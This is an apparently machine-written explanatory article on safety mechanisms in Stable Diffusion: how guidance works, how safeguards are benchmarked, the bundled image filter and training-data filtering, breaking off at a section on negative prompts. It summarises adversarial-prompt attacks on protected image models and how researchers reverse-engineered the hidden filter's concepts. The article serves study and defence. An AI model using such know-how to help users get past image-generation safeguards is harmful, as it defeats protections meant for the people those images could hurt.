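# Safety mechanisms in Stable Diffusion and how they fail: negative prompts, safety guidance and concept removal

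## How does Stable Diffusion make an image, and where can safety be added?

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, neural networks that turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. The company Stability AI released it publicly on 22 August 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with support from the research collective EleutherAI and from LAION, the German non-profit that assembled the training images. Other well-known image models that year, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, ran only on their owners' servers. Stability AI released both the code and the weights, the roughly one billion learned numbers that determine what the model does. Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that "they released the whole thing". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion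 Public Release* lists a requirement of 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, which many home computers had.

That first public version was 1.4. Version 2.0 came three months later, after Stability AI had filtered explicit images out of the training data. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model that makes larger images, followed in July 2023. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out in June 2024, but Stability AI conceded in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that it "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations". Its replacement, Stable Diffusion 3.5, was introduced in October 2024 and is still the newest version. It has a Large variant with 8.1 billion parameters, a faster Large Turbo, and a Medium with 2.5 billion that runs on consumer hardware. In 2026 Stability AI still described it as the company's most powerful image model on its product page, *Stable Diffusion 3.5*.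 Stability AI (2026) reported more than 350 million downloads of all Stable Diffusion models when it announced a funding round that August.

Stable Diffusion needs safety mechanisms because of its training data. The developers trained version 1 on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by Rombach's research group CompVis, lists filters for image size, estimated "aesthetics" score and likely watermarks, but none for nudity or violence. CompVis warned that LAION-5B "contains adult material and is not fit for product use" without further safety mechanisms.

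A model trained on such a collection learns to reproduce what it contains, including pornography, because the training objective doesn't distinguish pornographic images from others. The model also learns associations that are only implicit in the data, which Schramowski and colleagues (2023) describe in *Safe Latent Diffusion* as general knowledge. If the web's pictures for an ordinary word are often sexual, a prompt containing that word can produce a sexual image the user didn't ask for. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, therefore wanted to suppress nudity especially when the prompt doesn't mention it.

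### From prompt to picture

CompVis uses a harmless prompt as its example, "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", and it will do here.

The text encoder handles the prompt first. In version 1, this is the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Together these vectors are the text embedding. The rest of the system receives only this embedding, so two prompts with no words in common can produce very similar pictures if their embeddings are close together.

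Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computing time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the work into a compressed representation called a latent. They first trained two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. In Stable Diffusion 1, the latent is eight times smaller than the image on each side and has four channels instead of the image's three colour channels. A 512 by 512 pixel image, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent, which takes 16,384. A new image has nothing to encode, so the program starts with a latent filled with random numbers, or noise. A setting called the seed determines these numbers, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different image.

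Next comes the network at the centre of the system, a U-Net, which shrinks its input to capture the overall layout and then enlarges it again to restore the detail. Its job is noise prediction: given an unfinished image, it estimates the noise in it. To train it, the developers took a captioned image, encoded it, added a random amount of noise and had the network work out what they had added. Write z for the noisy latent, p for the text embedding of the caption, ε for the noise that the developers really added and e(z,p) for the network's prediction. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over all images and noise levels:

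‖ε − e(z,p)‖²

(The network also receives the noise level as an input, which the notation here leaves out.)

To generate an image, the program runs the trained network on pure noise. It uses the network's noise prediction to calculate what the clean latent would look like, then moves the current latent part of the way there, to a slightly lower level of noise. The program repeats this with a new prediction at each step. CompVis used 50 steps in its evaluations, while the Turbo variant of version 3.5 needs four. Broadly, the early steps settle the composition, such as a rider-shaped mass on a horse-shaped one above reddish ground, and the later steps add details such as the bridle and the visor.

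The prompt influences each of these predictions through cross-attention layers, which Rombach and colleagues built into the U-Net using the standard attention formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. Each location in the latent supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (a row each of K and V); d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer compares a location's query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives the location the weighted sum of the values. Where a horse is forming, most of that sum tends to come from the token "horse".

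Other parts of the network besides cross-attention also contribute to a horse. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car", while the self-attention layers, in which parts of the image attend to one another, contributed whether or not the word was there. This complicates removing a concept from the model, because cutting its link to a word leaves intact much of what the model uses to draw it.

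After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. The result is the first image that an ordinary image classifier could inspect.

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 differ from the process described above in two ways. They replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image vectors in shared attention layers, and this transformer predicts a direction of travel between noise and image instead of the noise itself. They otherwise use the same loop and guidance. Much of the published safety research concerns version 1, so the U-Net with its cross-attention is the more relevant design here.

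### Classifier-free guidance

Without further guidance, the loop follows the prompt only loosely. An early remedy was to train a second network, a classifier, to recognise the wanted content in noisy images, and to use it to steer every step towards that content. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for a classifier by blanking out the description for a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learned to predict noise with and without a description. The developers of Stable Diffusion did this with 10% of the captions when they trained versions 1.3 and 1.4.

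When it generates an image, the program gets two noise predictions at every step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. (*Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a university teaching notebook, has code that stacks two copies of the latent so that the network can make both in one pass.) It combines them like this:

guided prediction = e(z) + s·(e(z,p) − e(z))

- z is the current noisy latent.
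- p is the text embedding of the prompt.
- e(z) is the noise prediction without a prompt; in practice, with an empty one.
- e(z,p) is the noise prediction with the prompt.
- s is the guidance scale, a number that the user or the service chooses.

The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and s multiplies it.

Each prediction contains 16,384 numbers, one for every number in the latent, and the formula applies to them one at a time. Suppose that for one of them e(z) = 0.10 and e(z,p) = 0.30, and that s = 7.5, the value in CompVis' example code. The formula multiplies the difference, 0.20, by 7.5 to get 1.50, then adds the original 0.10 to get 1.60, which is more than five times as large as either prediction. With s = 0 the result is 0.10, and the prompt has no effect. With s = 1 it is 0.30, the network's plain prediction for the prompt.

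Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w)·e(z,p) − w·e(z), where s = 1 + w. The example becomes 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.10, which is again 1.60. The minus sign shows that, with any scale above 1, guidance pushes the image towards the prompt and away from what the model would have made without one. As the scale goes up, the images match the prompt better but vary less. Ho and Salimans measured this trade-off, and *Generative Models* (2026) still gives it as the method's main drawback.

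The difference between two noise predictions carries this kind of information because of Bayes' rule. The probability that a given image fits a prompt is proportional to the probability of the image given the prompt, divided by the probability of the image overall. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and a noise prediction is, up to sign and scale, an estimate of how the log-probability changes as the image changes. Subtracting one prediction from the other therefore gives the direction in which the image becomes more recognisable as a match for the prompt, as if the model contained a classifier. Ho and Salimans caution that this holds exactly only for perfect predictions, and that the difference between a real network's two estimates need not correspond to any classifier.

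This arithmetic is useful for safety because it works for any text. The program can replace the empty prompt in the comparison with other text, or use more than two predictions. The formula can include a description of unwanted content, with the sign set so that each step moves away from that content.

### Five places for a safeguard

The process offers five points at which someone can intervene:

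1. Training data: the developers can take unwanted images out of the collection before training begins, as Stability AI did for version 2.0.
2. Prompt: the program can check the text for forbidden words or meanings and refuse it before any picture exists.
3. Guidance: the program can change the guidance formula so that every step steers away from unwanted content, which is what negative prompts and safety guidance do.
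4. Weights: the developers can train the finished model a little further so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, a technique that researchers call concept removal or concept erasure.
5. Finished image: a classifier can inspect the decoded picture and withhold it, as the filter that Stability AI bundled with the 2022 release does.

The points where safety can be added differ greatly in cost. According to CompVis, training version 1 took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. A developer who later discovers a problem in the data would have to retrain the model on a similar scale, so Gandikota and colleagues consider data filtering a very costly way to fix problems found late. Adding a rule for prompts or changing the guidance formula takes some programming but no training of the image model.

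Cleaner training data and edited weights shape the model file, so their effects are present in every copy of it. Prompt checks, guidance terms and image filters are part of the program that runs the model, and they work only while that program uses them.

### Two kinds of user

How much this matters depends on who is using the model. Stability AI lets customers run Stable Diffusion 3.5 on their own machines or use it through the company's API and web applications.

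A person who uses a hosted service types a prompt and gets back a picture or a refusal. The service may also let them choose a negative prompt, a guidance scale or a seed. Some services accept pictures too; AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has Stability AI tools that start from a user's sketch. The user cannot see the embedding or the noise predictions, or change the code. Researchers call this black-box access. The operator can apply all five safeguards at once and tighten any of them without asking the user. The user controls only the input, but can reword a prompt and try again, by hand or with software that tries many variants.

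Someone who holds the weights has white-box access and controls the program, so they can remove any check on the prompt or the finished image. Stability AI told users in 2022 that the settings of its image filter "can be readily adjusted". They can also bypass the text encoder and give the U-Net an embedding that corresponds to no sentence, since the U-Net accepts any vectors of the right size. They can calculate how a small change in the input would change each noise prediction, which makes searching for an adversarial prompt (an input meant to draw forbidden content out of a protected model) far more efficient than guessing. And they can train the weights further on pictures they choose, including pictures of whatever the developers removed.

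The safeguards in the surrounding program therefore offer little protection against this second user, and safety depends mostly on the training data and on concept removal. Gandikota and colleagues designed their removal method with such a user in mind. They wrote in 2023 that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and a good deal of later research has tested that claim.

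## How do researchers measure whether a safety mechanism works?

Researchers test a safety mechanism by running prompts through the protected model, deciding which of the resulting pictures are forbidden, and turning those decisions into a score. Published tests differ in all three steps, and the same mechanism can look strong in one paper and weak in another.

### Prompts from ordinary users

The standard test of everyday use is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which Schramowski and colleagues released with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, a website that stores pictures people have made with Stable Diffusion and the prompts they used, for 26 words and phrases covering seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They collected the prompts for the top 250 pictures from each search and had 4,703 after removing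 duplicates.

Lexica found these pictures by comparing CLIP embeddings, not by looking for the search words in the prompts. As a result, I2P contains many prompts that don't sound violent or sexual but produce violent or sexual pictures. Schramowski and colleagues ran the prompts through Perspective, which scores text for toxicity automatically, and it rated only 1.5% of them toxic. The rank correlation between a prompt's toxicity and the share of inappropriate images it produced was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Yet when unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt, 39% of the images were inappropriate.

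This suggests that word lists would not work well as filters. A filter that blocked every toxic prompt in I2P would stop about 70 prompts and let more than 4,600 through. A list written for image prompts would probably do better, because toxicity scores mostly detect hostile language, not descriptions of wounds or bodies. But Schramowski and colleagues found no apparent link between the frequent words in I2P and the inappropriate images.

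I2P contains only prompts whose images had already turned up in searches for unpleasant content, so the 39% is not the rate an average user should expect. I2P is also a poor measure of how well a mechanism withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

### Prompts built to defeat a defence

Researchers mostly test safety mechanisms with four sets of adversarial prompts, each named after the attack program that produces it. All four programs appeared at conferences in 2024, and defence papers were still using them in late 2026.

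| Test set | Makers | Access | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Yu-Lin Tsai, Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues | A text encoder, but not the protected model's weights | Whether a prompt can carry a concept in its embedding without naming it |
| MMA-Diffusion | Yijun Yang, Ruiyuan Gao and colleagues | Works against open models and closed services | Whether altered wording gets past prompt filters; a companion attack on images tests the final image check |
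| P4D (Prompting4Debugging) | Zhi-Yi Chin, Chieh-Ming Jiang and colleagues | White-box | Whether some prompt makes a protected model produce what it should not |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Yimeng Zhang, Jinghan Jia and colleagues | White-box | Whether a model still produces a concept after its developers removed it |

The white-box programs can search for new prompts against each defence. Reusing the prompts from one search as a fixed list takes less compute, but a defence may pass only because the prompts came from a search against a different model. Some newer attacks use no prompt and test whether the image network still contains the concept.

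Two papers can use the same test set and still get very different results. *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) ran unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on UnlearnDiffAtk prompts and classed 27% of the images as unsafe. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a 100% attack success rate for the same model under an attack of the same name. *SP-Guard* averaged the verdicts of four detectors, while *VisualErase* used a single nudity detector and counted a success if either the original prompt or the attack produced nudity. A defence's score therefore means little without the unprotected model's score on the same test.

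### Detectors and their errors

Generating ten images for each I2P prompt produces 47,030 images, so researchers label them with software. For nudity, most use NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each a label and a confidence score. Q16, a classifier built on CLIP, sorts images more broadly into acceptable and inappropriate. Recent papers increasingly use vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image. One of these, LlavaGuard, specialises in safety.

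Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested the two older detectors on images whose contents they knew. NudeNet found 57% of the nude images that Stable Diffusion had generated and about half of the nude images from real-world collections. About 99% of the images it flagged were nude. Q16 found less than 6% of the generated nudes. Liu and colleagues suggest that generated images differ too much from Q16's training images. Another likely reason is that those training images contained very little nudity.

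Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet can also raise false alarms. When they attacked their own protected model with UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, but a stricter check found no recognisable nudity in any of them. NudeNet had flagged blurred areas, men's bare chests, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets. The stricter check combines NudeNet's score with LlavaGuard's answers to two questions. On 83 images with known answers, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity. The team was also evaluating its own defence, and its standard counts a heavily blurred body as a success.

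Both findings can be right, because the two teams tested NudeNet on different kinds of harmless images. Liu and colleagues' harmless generated images came from prompts with the nudity removed, so most were probably easy to classify. A protected model under attack produces many borderline images, with bodies half covered or smeared. Missed nudity makes any model look safer than it is, protected or not, while false alarms on borderline images mainly make the protected model look less safe than it is.

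Q16 also raises false alarms. Under the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the detectors still flagged 9% of the I2P images. Schramowski and colleagues put Q16's false-positive rate at about 9% too, and assume that most of those flags were mistakes. If so, the true share of inappropriate images is much lower than 9%, but a test with Q16 cannot measure how much lower.

Vision-language models can take the whole scene into account. *CGCE* (2025) added GPT-4o mini as a judge because a fixed list of body parts may not match what people consider unsafe. But these models don't always agree with other classifiers. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the same defences with LlavaGuard and with an older classifier that has a separate output for each kind of unsafe content. For political images, the older classifier flagged 36% as unsafe both for unprotected Stable Diffusion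 and for the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. LlavaGuard flagged 22% without the defence and 9% with it, a drop of more than half.

### What counts as nudity?

Researchers using the same detector must still choose which body parts to count and the minimum confidence for a detection. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counts only exposed genitals. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses four NudeNet labels, for the anus, female breasts, and female and male genitals, at a confidence of at least 0.7. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses nine, including feet, armpits and bellies, at 0.6. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8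 to reduce false alarms.

The choice of body parts can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) contains NudeNet counts on I2P for each body part, before and after several defences. The image generator is not Stable Diffusion, but the arithmetic of counting is the same. One of the defences is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a form of concept removal. Adding up its counts under three definitions gives:

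| Definition of nudity | Detections before | Detections after UCE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine labels | 1,042 | 646 | 38% fewer |
| Female breasts, genitals and anus | 286 | 326 | 14% more |
| Genitals only | 3 | 22 | about seven times as many |

Armpits, bellies and feet account for 711 of the original 1,042 detections. A paper using the broad definition would report that UCE removed more than a third of the nudity, while one using either narrow definition would report an increase. The last row is based on very few detections, but the count for female breasts alone also rose, from 283 to 303.

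### Attack success rate

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or prompts that yield the forbidden content according to a stated detector. The rate depends on which of the two is counted. If a researcher generates 25 images from each prompt, the rate by attempt is the share of all images that the detector flags, while the rate by prompt is the share of prompts with at least one flagged image.

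If each image has the same chance p of showing the forbidden content, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K images is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 5% and K = 25, this is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. The failure rate has risen from 5% to 72% because the researcher made more attempts, not because the defence got weaker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which is about attacks on language models, gives the same formula and warns that real requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the prompts never work and the other half work 10% of the time. The average per image is still 5%, but only 46% of the prompts succeed within 25 images. A reader therefore can't convert between per-image and per-prompt scores without knowing how the successes are spread across prompts.

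Detector errors build up in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 9% of harmless images and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one image in a batch of 25 harmless ones about 91% of the time. With many attempts per prompt, a model that never produced forbidden images could still score very badly.

The score per prompt still suits a patient attacker who can generate images for free and needs only one to succeed, while the score per image better describes what happens when someone uses a prompt once. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), another study of language models, points out that the two scores estimate different quantities, so ranking attacks by a mixture of them is meaningless.

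An attack's measured success also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting noise for an image. Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argued that earlier attacks had tuned each adversarial prompt to one seed. Many of those prompts stop working when the seed changes. The team ran P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk again without fixing the seed, making 50 prompts with each attack and ten images from each prompt. On a model meant to have Van Gogh's style removed, the attacks succeeded 6.6% and 5.4% of the time, compared with 3.4% with no attack.

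This criticism matters most for hosted services that choose the seed themselves, because someone who runs the model at home can set whatever seed the prompt needs. It applies less clearly to Ring-A-Bell, which Beerens and colleagues did not re-test and which searches among text embeddings without using the seed. A search designed to work across seeds succeeded much more often against most of the protected models, so the low scores do not show that those models were safe.

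### What protection costs

Researchers also measure how a mechanism affects ordinary pictures, because a model that returned a blank image for every prompt would get a perfect safety score. According to *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), changes strong enough to suppress a concept tend to affect unrelated content, while changes that preserve unrelated content leave openings for adversarial prompts.

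The most common measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and the FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together within each set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Researchers usually generate 30,000 images from the captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but the same unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 14.0 in Xiang and colleagues' tests and 19.4 in Yu and Moon's. That gap is larger than many of the differences between defences, so only FID values from the same paper are worth comparing.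 Schramowski and colleagues cautioned that such scores don't necessarily match what users prefer, and also asked people to compare the images.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so a higher score means a closer match. The score is a poor test of whether a concept has been removed. Liu and colleagues scored images with and without nudity against prompts that did and didn't mention nudity, and the four sets of scores overlapped heavily.

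A third measure, LPIPS, compares two individual pictures by their visual features, with 0 meaning no difference. Yu and Moon use it to measure how much a defence changes the image that the unprotected model would have made. A defence is supposed to change the image when the prompt is harmful, so the lowest value isn't necessarily the best.

FID and the CLIP score are averages over thousands of everyday scenes, so they could easily miss the loss of one neighbouring concept. A model that lost Monet's style along with Van Gogh's would still draw kitchens and buses as well as before. Researchers therefore also prompt the model for specific concepts it should still be able to draw and score the images with a classifier. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses two such scores, one for unrelated concepts of the same type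 and one for concepts of other types. If Van Gogh's style were removed, the first would cover other painters and the second objects such as churches.

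## What do the built-in image filter and filtered training data prevent?

Stability AI bundled an image filter with version 1.4 in August 2022, then filtered the training data for version 2.0 that November. Both safeguards mostly reduce nudity and are much less effective against violence.

### How the filter decides

The filter relies on CLIP, the image-and-caption model whose text half encodes the prompts in version 1. Once the decoder has produced the finished image, CLIP's image half turns it into a vector of 768 numbers. The filter then compares this vector with 17 fixed ones, which the developers made by running words and short phrases for unwanted content through CLIP's text half. It uses cosine similarity, as the CLIP score does:

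similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the image's vector and b is the vector of one concept. If the image's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the program shows a black picture instead.

Three further vectors represent depictions of children. If an image is close to one of them, the filter becomes stricter by slightly lowering all 17 thresholds, but it doesn't block the image for that reason alone.

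The following scores are invented, and the filter in this example has only two concepts:

| | Concept A (threshold 0.20) | Concept B (threshold 0.22) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | Shown |
| Image 2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | Blocked, because it exceeds the threshold for B |
| Image 3 | 0.19 | 0.17 | Shown |

If image 3 also came close to one of the three extra concepts, and the filter lowered both thresholds by 0.02, the threshold for A would be 0.18 and the filter would block the image.

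Because a single vector has to summarise the whole picture, it can miss something that takes up only a small part of it.

### The 2022 audit

The developers published the filter's code without documentation and supplied the blocked concepts only as vectors, so nobody could read what the filter was supposed to block. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the concepts by running long lists of words through CLIP and looking for matching vectors. This took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent. They matched 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. They later learned of a list of the concepts in a LAION code repository that nothing linked to, and it confirmed that their method had worked.

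All 17 of the filter's concepts were about nudity or sex. None covered violence or gore, and the filter let violent images through when the team tested it. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people.

The team also found false positives. They generated 15 harmless images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked eight. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's or Penélope Cruz's, or with "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump close to one of the blocked concepts. This single example is not an estimate of the error rate, but nobody could have predicted it from a list of forbidden words.

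When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the list to spare users explicit terms. The team thought this was a valid point but considered the disadvantages greater. A company building an app on Stable Diffusion couldn't tell that it needed a separate check for violence, and a hidden list could conceal censorship. The team recommended that developers document their safety measures, publish known failures and give researchers a contact for reporting new ones. They cited the long-standing computer security principle that a system shouldn't depend on the secrecy of its parts. Their case is strong here because hiding the list offered so little protection. The developers could also have spared users the explicit terms by describing the categories in general language.

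### How much does the filter catch?

Some explicit images got past the filter in ordinary use. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of pictures people made with Stable Diffusion on a public chat server, contained explicit images that neither the filter nor the server's moderators had caught.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, measured the filter on I2P while testing a defence of their own. They used version 1.4 and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They also tested version 2.1, which Stability AI trained on filtered data:

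| I2P category | Version 1.4, no filter | Version 1.4 with image filter | Version 2.1 (filtered data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% | 15% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% | 27% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% | 35% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% | 25% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| Overall | 27% | 21% | 24% |

The filter cut unsafe images by about two thirds in the sexual category but by only an eighth in the violence category, as expected from its list of concepts. The small reductions outside the sexual category probably came from images that also showed nudity. The filter removed 73% of the nudity generated from a set of short, harmless-sounding prompts, but only 54% from a set of 200 explicit ones.

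### Filtering the training data

LAION had already labelled images in LAION-5B that might be inappropriate and let users decide whether to exclude them. The developers of Stable Diffusion version 1 could therefore have left out many explicit images without building a detector, but according to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, they kept the labelled images in.

Gandikota and colleagues used versions 1.4 and 2.0 to generate one image each for all 4,703 I2P prompts, then ran NudeNet on the results. NudeNet flagged exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a drop of 48%. About one prompt in eleven still led to a flagged image in version 2.0.

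This comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the filtering, because Stability AI also changed the text encoder for version 2.0. Schramowski and colleagues call it "essentially a different model". They also note that the filtering did not cover the text encoder's training data, so the encoder could still represent sexual concepts.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran the controlled experiment that was missing. Two of them, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting, had also worked on *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model several times and changed only the training images. Each trained model then produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts likely to draw out unsafe content. LlavaGuard judged the results:

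| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, harmless prompts | Unsafe output, risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Filtering clearly helped with the risky prompts, and most of the benefit came from removing the last few per cent of unsafe images. The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a training set of one million images instead of eight million, the share of unsafe output across all prompts rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

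With harmless prompts, filtering made no measurable difference. That result may not carry over to Stable Diffusion 1, because most of the team's training images came from other image generators, while LAION's came from the web, where an ordinary word can appear alongside many sexual images.

### Why is filtering incomplete?

The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe output for 18.3% of the risky prompts, possibly because the detector had missed some unsafe training images. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues kept only the images that four different detectors all classified as safe, discarding another 14.7% of the collection. Unsafe output across all prompts fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They conclude that the model can create unsafe images from safe elements. For example, it might combine people lying on the ground with spilled red liquid to produce what looks like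 a violent injury.

Filtering the training data reduced nudity and sexual content the most, and hardly reduced hate and self-harm. A model must be trained on images of bodies to draw them accurately, but a humiliating scene may consist of ordinary people and objects, so there is often no obvious image to remove.

Detectors also differ in what they flag for removal. Of the team's eight million training images, LlavaGuard flagged 1.2%, Stable Diffusion's own image filter flagged 2.4%, and LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta, flagged 12.8%. For *MONET* (2026), an open collection of training images, researchers sorted pictures by their detector scores and found a gradual change from harmless to explicit, with no natural cut-off.

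Later training can undo part of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues trained their models a little further on about 3,000 attractive images that the four detectors had judged safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model was still safer than the others, but by a smaller margin. The team suspects the extra training made the model better at realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones.

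### What does filtering cost?

A strict filter also removes many harmless pictures. OpenAI set its filters for DALL-E 2 to catch nearly all sexual and violent images, even if that meant many false alarms, because a developer can add data later but making a model forget is much harder. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that the filters removed about 5% of the data and that most of the removed images broke no rule. For *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), researchers applied a cut-off they considered conservative to LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION-5B, and kept just over 90% of the images.

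Filtering training data can remove more images of women than of men. OpenAI's filters cut captions containing the word "woman" by 14%, but those containing "man" by only 6%. In an earlier model, filtering had made pictures of "a ceo" almost exclusively male. OpenAI suggested that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often and that its own classifiers might also be biased. Giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had thinned out nearly closed the gap. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for the next version and added narrower ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

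It is less clear whether filtering makes pictures worse. Gandikota and colleagues mention users' complaints that version 2.0 had lost quality after Stability AI removed explicit images and other subjects, and Stability AI filtered less aggressively for version 2.1. But Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss, with an FID of 28.1 for the fully filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one. However, their filter removed only 1.2% of the images, and FID on everyday scenes might not reflect a decline in how well a model draws bodies. Both findings could be right if only aggressive filtering noticeably reduces quality.

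Schramowski and colleagues objected in 2022 to removing all inappropriate images from the training data, because safety guidance can steer away from a concept only if the model has learned to recognise it. But when they added safety guidance to version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, the combination worked better than either safeguard alone, so the model had still learned enough for guidance to work. The objection would apply to perfect filtering, which nobody has achieved. It also matters less for a downloaded model, because the user can switch guidance off.

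### Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5

Stability AI has continued to filter its training data but has published little about how. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper behind version 3, reports the removal of sexually explicit images, images with low aesthetic scores and near-duplicates, but mentions no filter for violence. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025 and therefore the release of version 3.5, describes using in-house and open-source classifiers to detect explicit training images. The company also used fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs", small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour.

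Neither document gives the thresholds or the share of images removed. NVIDIA's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, a technical description of the model, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". Rando and colleagues' complaint about documentation therefore also applies to the training data.

In *Stable Safety*, Stability AI commits to filtering prompts and finished images in its own applications and API. These checks are part of the hosted service, so people who run Stable Diffusion 3.5 themselves have to arrange their own. The model description on Replicate's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* page recommends that developers test the model and add safeguards to suit their use.

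Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 with all external safeguards off, which shows what the model itself prevents. On one set of detailed unsafe prompts, 28% of images from the Large variant and 20% from Large Turbo were unsafe, compared with 30% to 61% from five newer models that combine language understanding with image generation. Stable Diffusion did better partly because it failed to understand the prompts. On 50 complicated prompts from an internet forum, the Large variant produced garbled images or images of text 80% of the time, and the classifier counted nearly all of these as safe. When the team rewrote the prompts to be harmless, 75.5% of the images were still garbled, so the failures had little to do with safety.

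Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 downloadable image models from various developers, released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while self-harm and hate rose most steeply, which is consistent with developers filtering sexual images but mostly not other categories. The newer models are also more capable, which could explain some of the rise.

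## How do negative prompts and safety guidance steer an image?

Negative prompts and safety guidance act while the model generates the image. Both use the model's own noise predictions for text describing the unwanted content. They need no separate classifier and, in their basic forms, no extra training.

### The negative prompt

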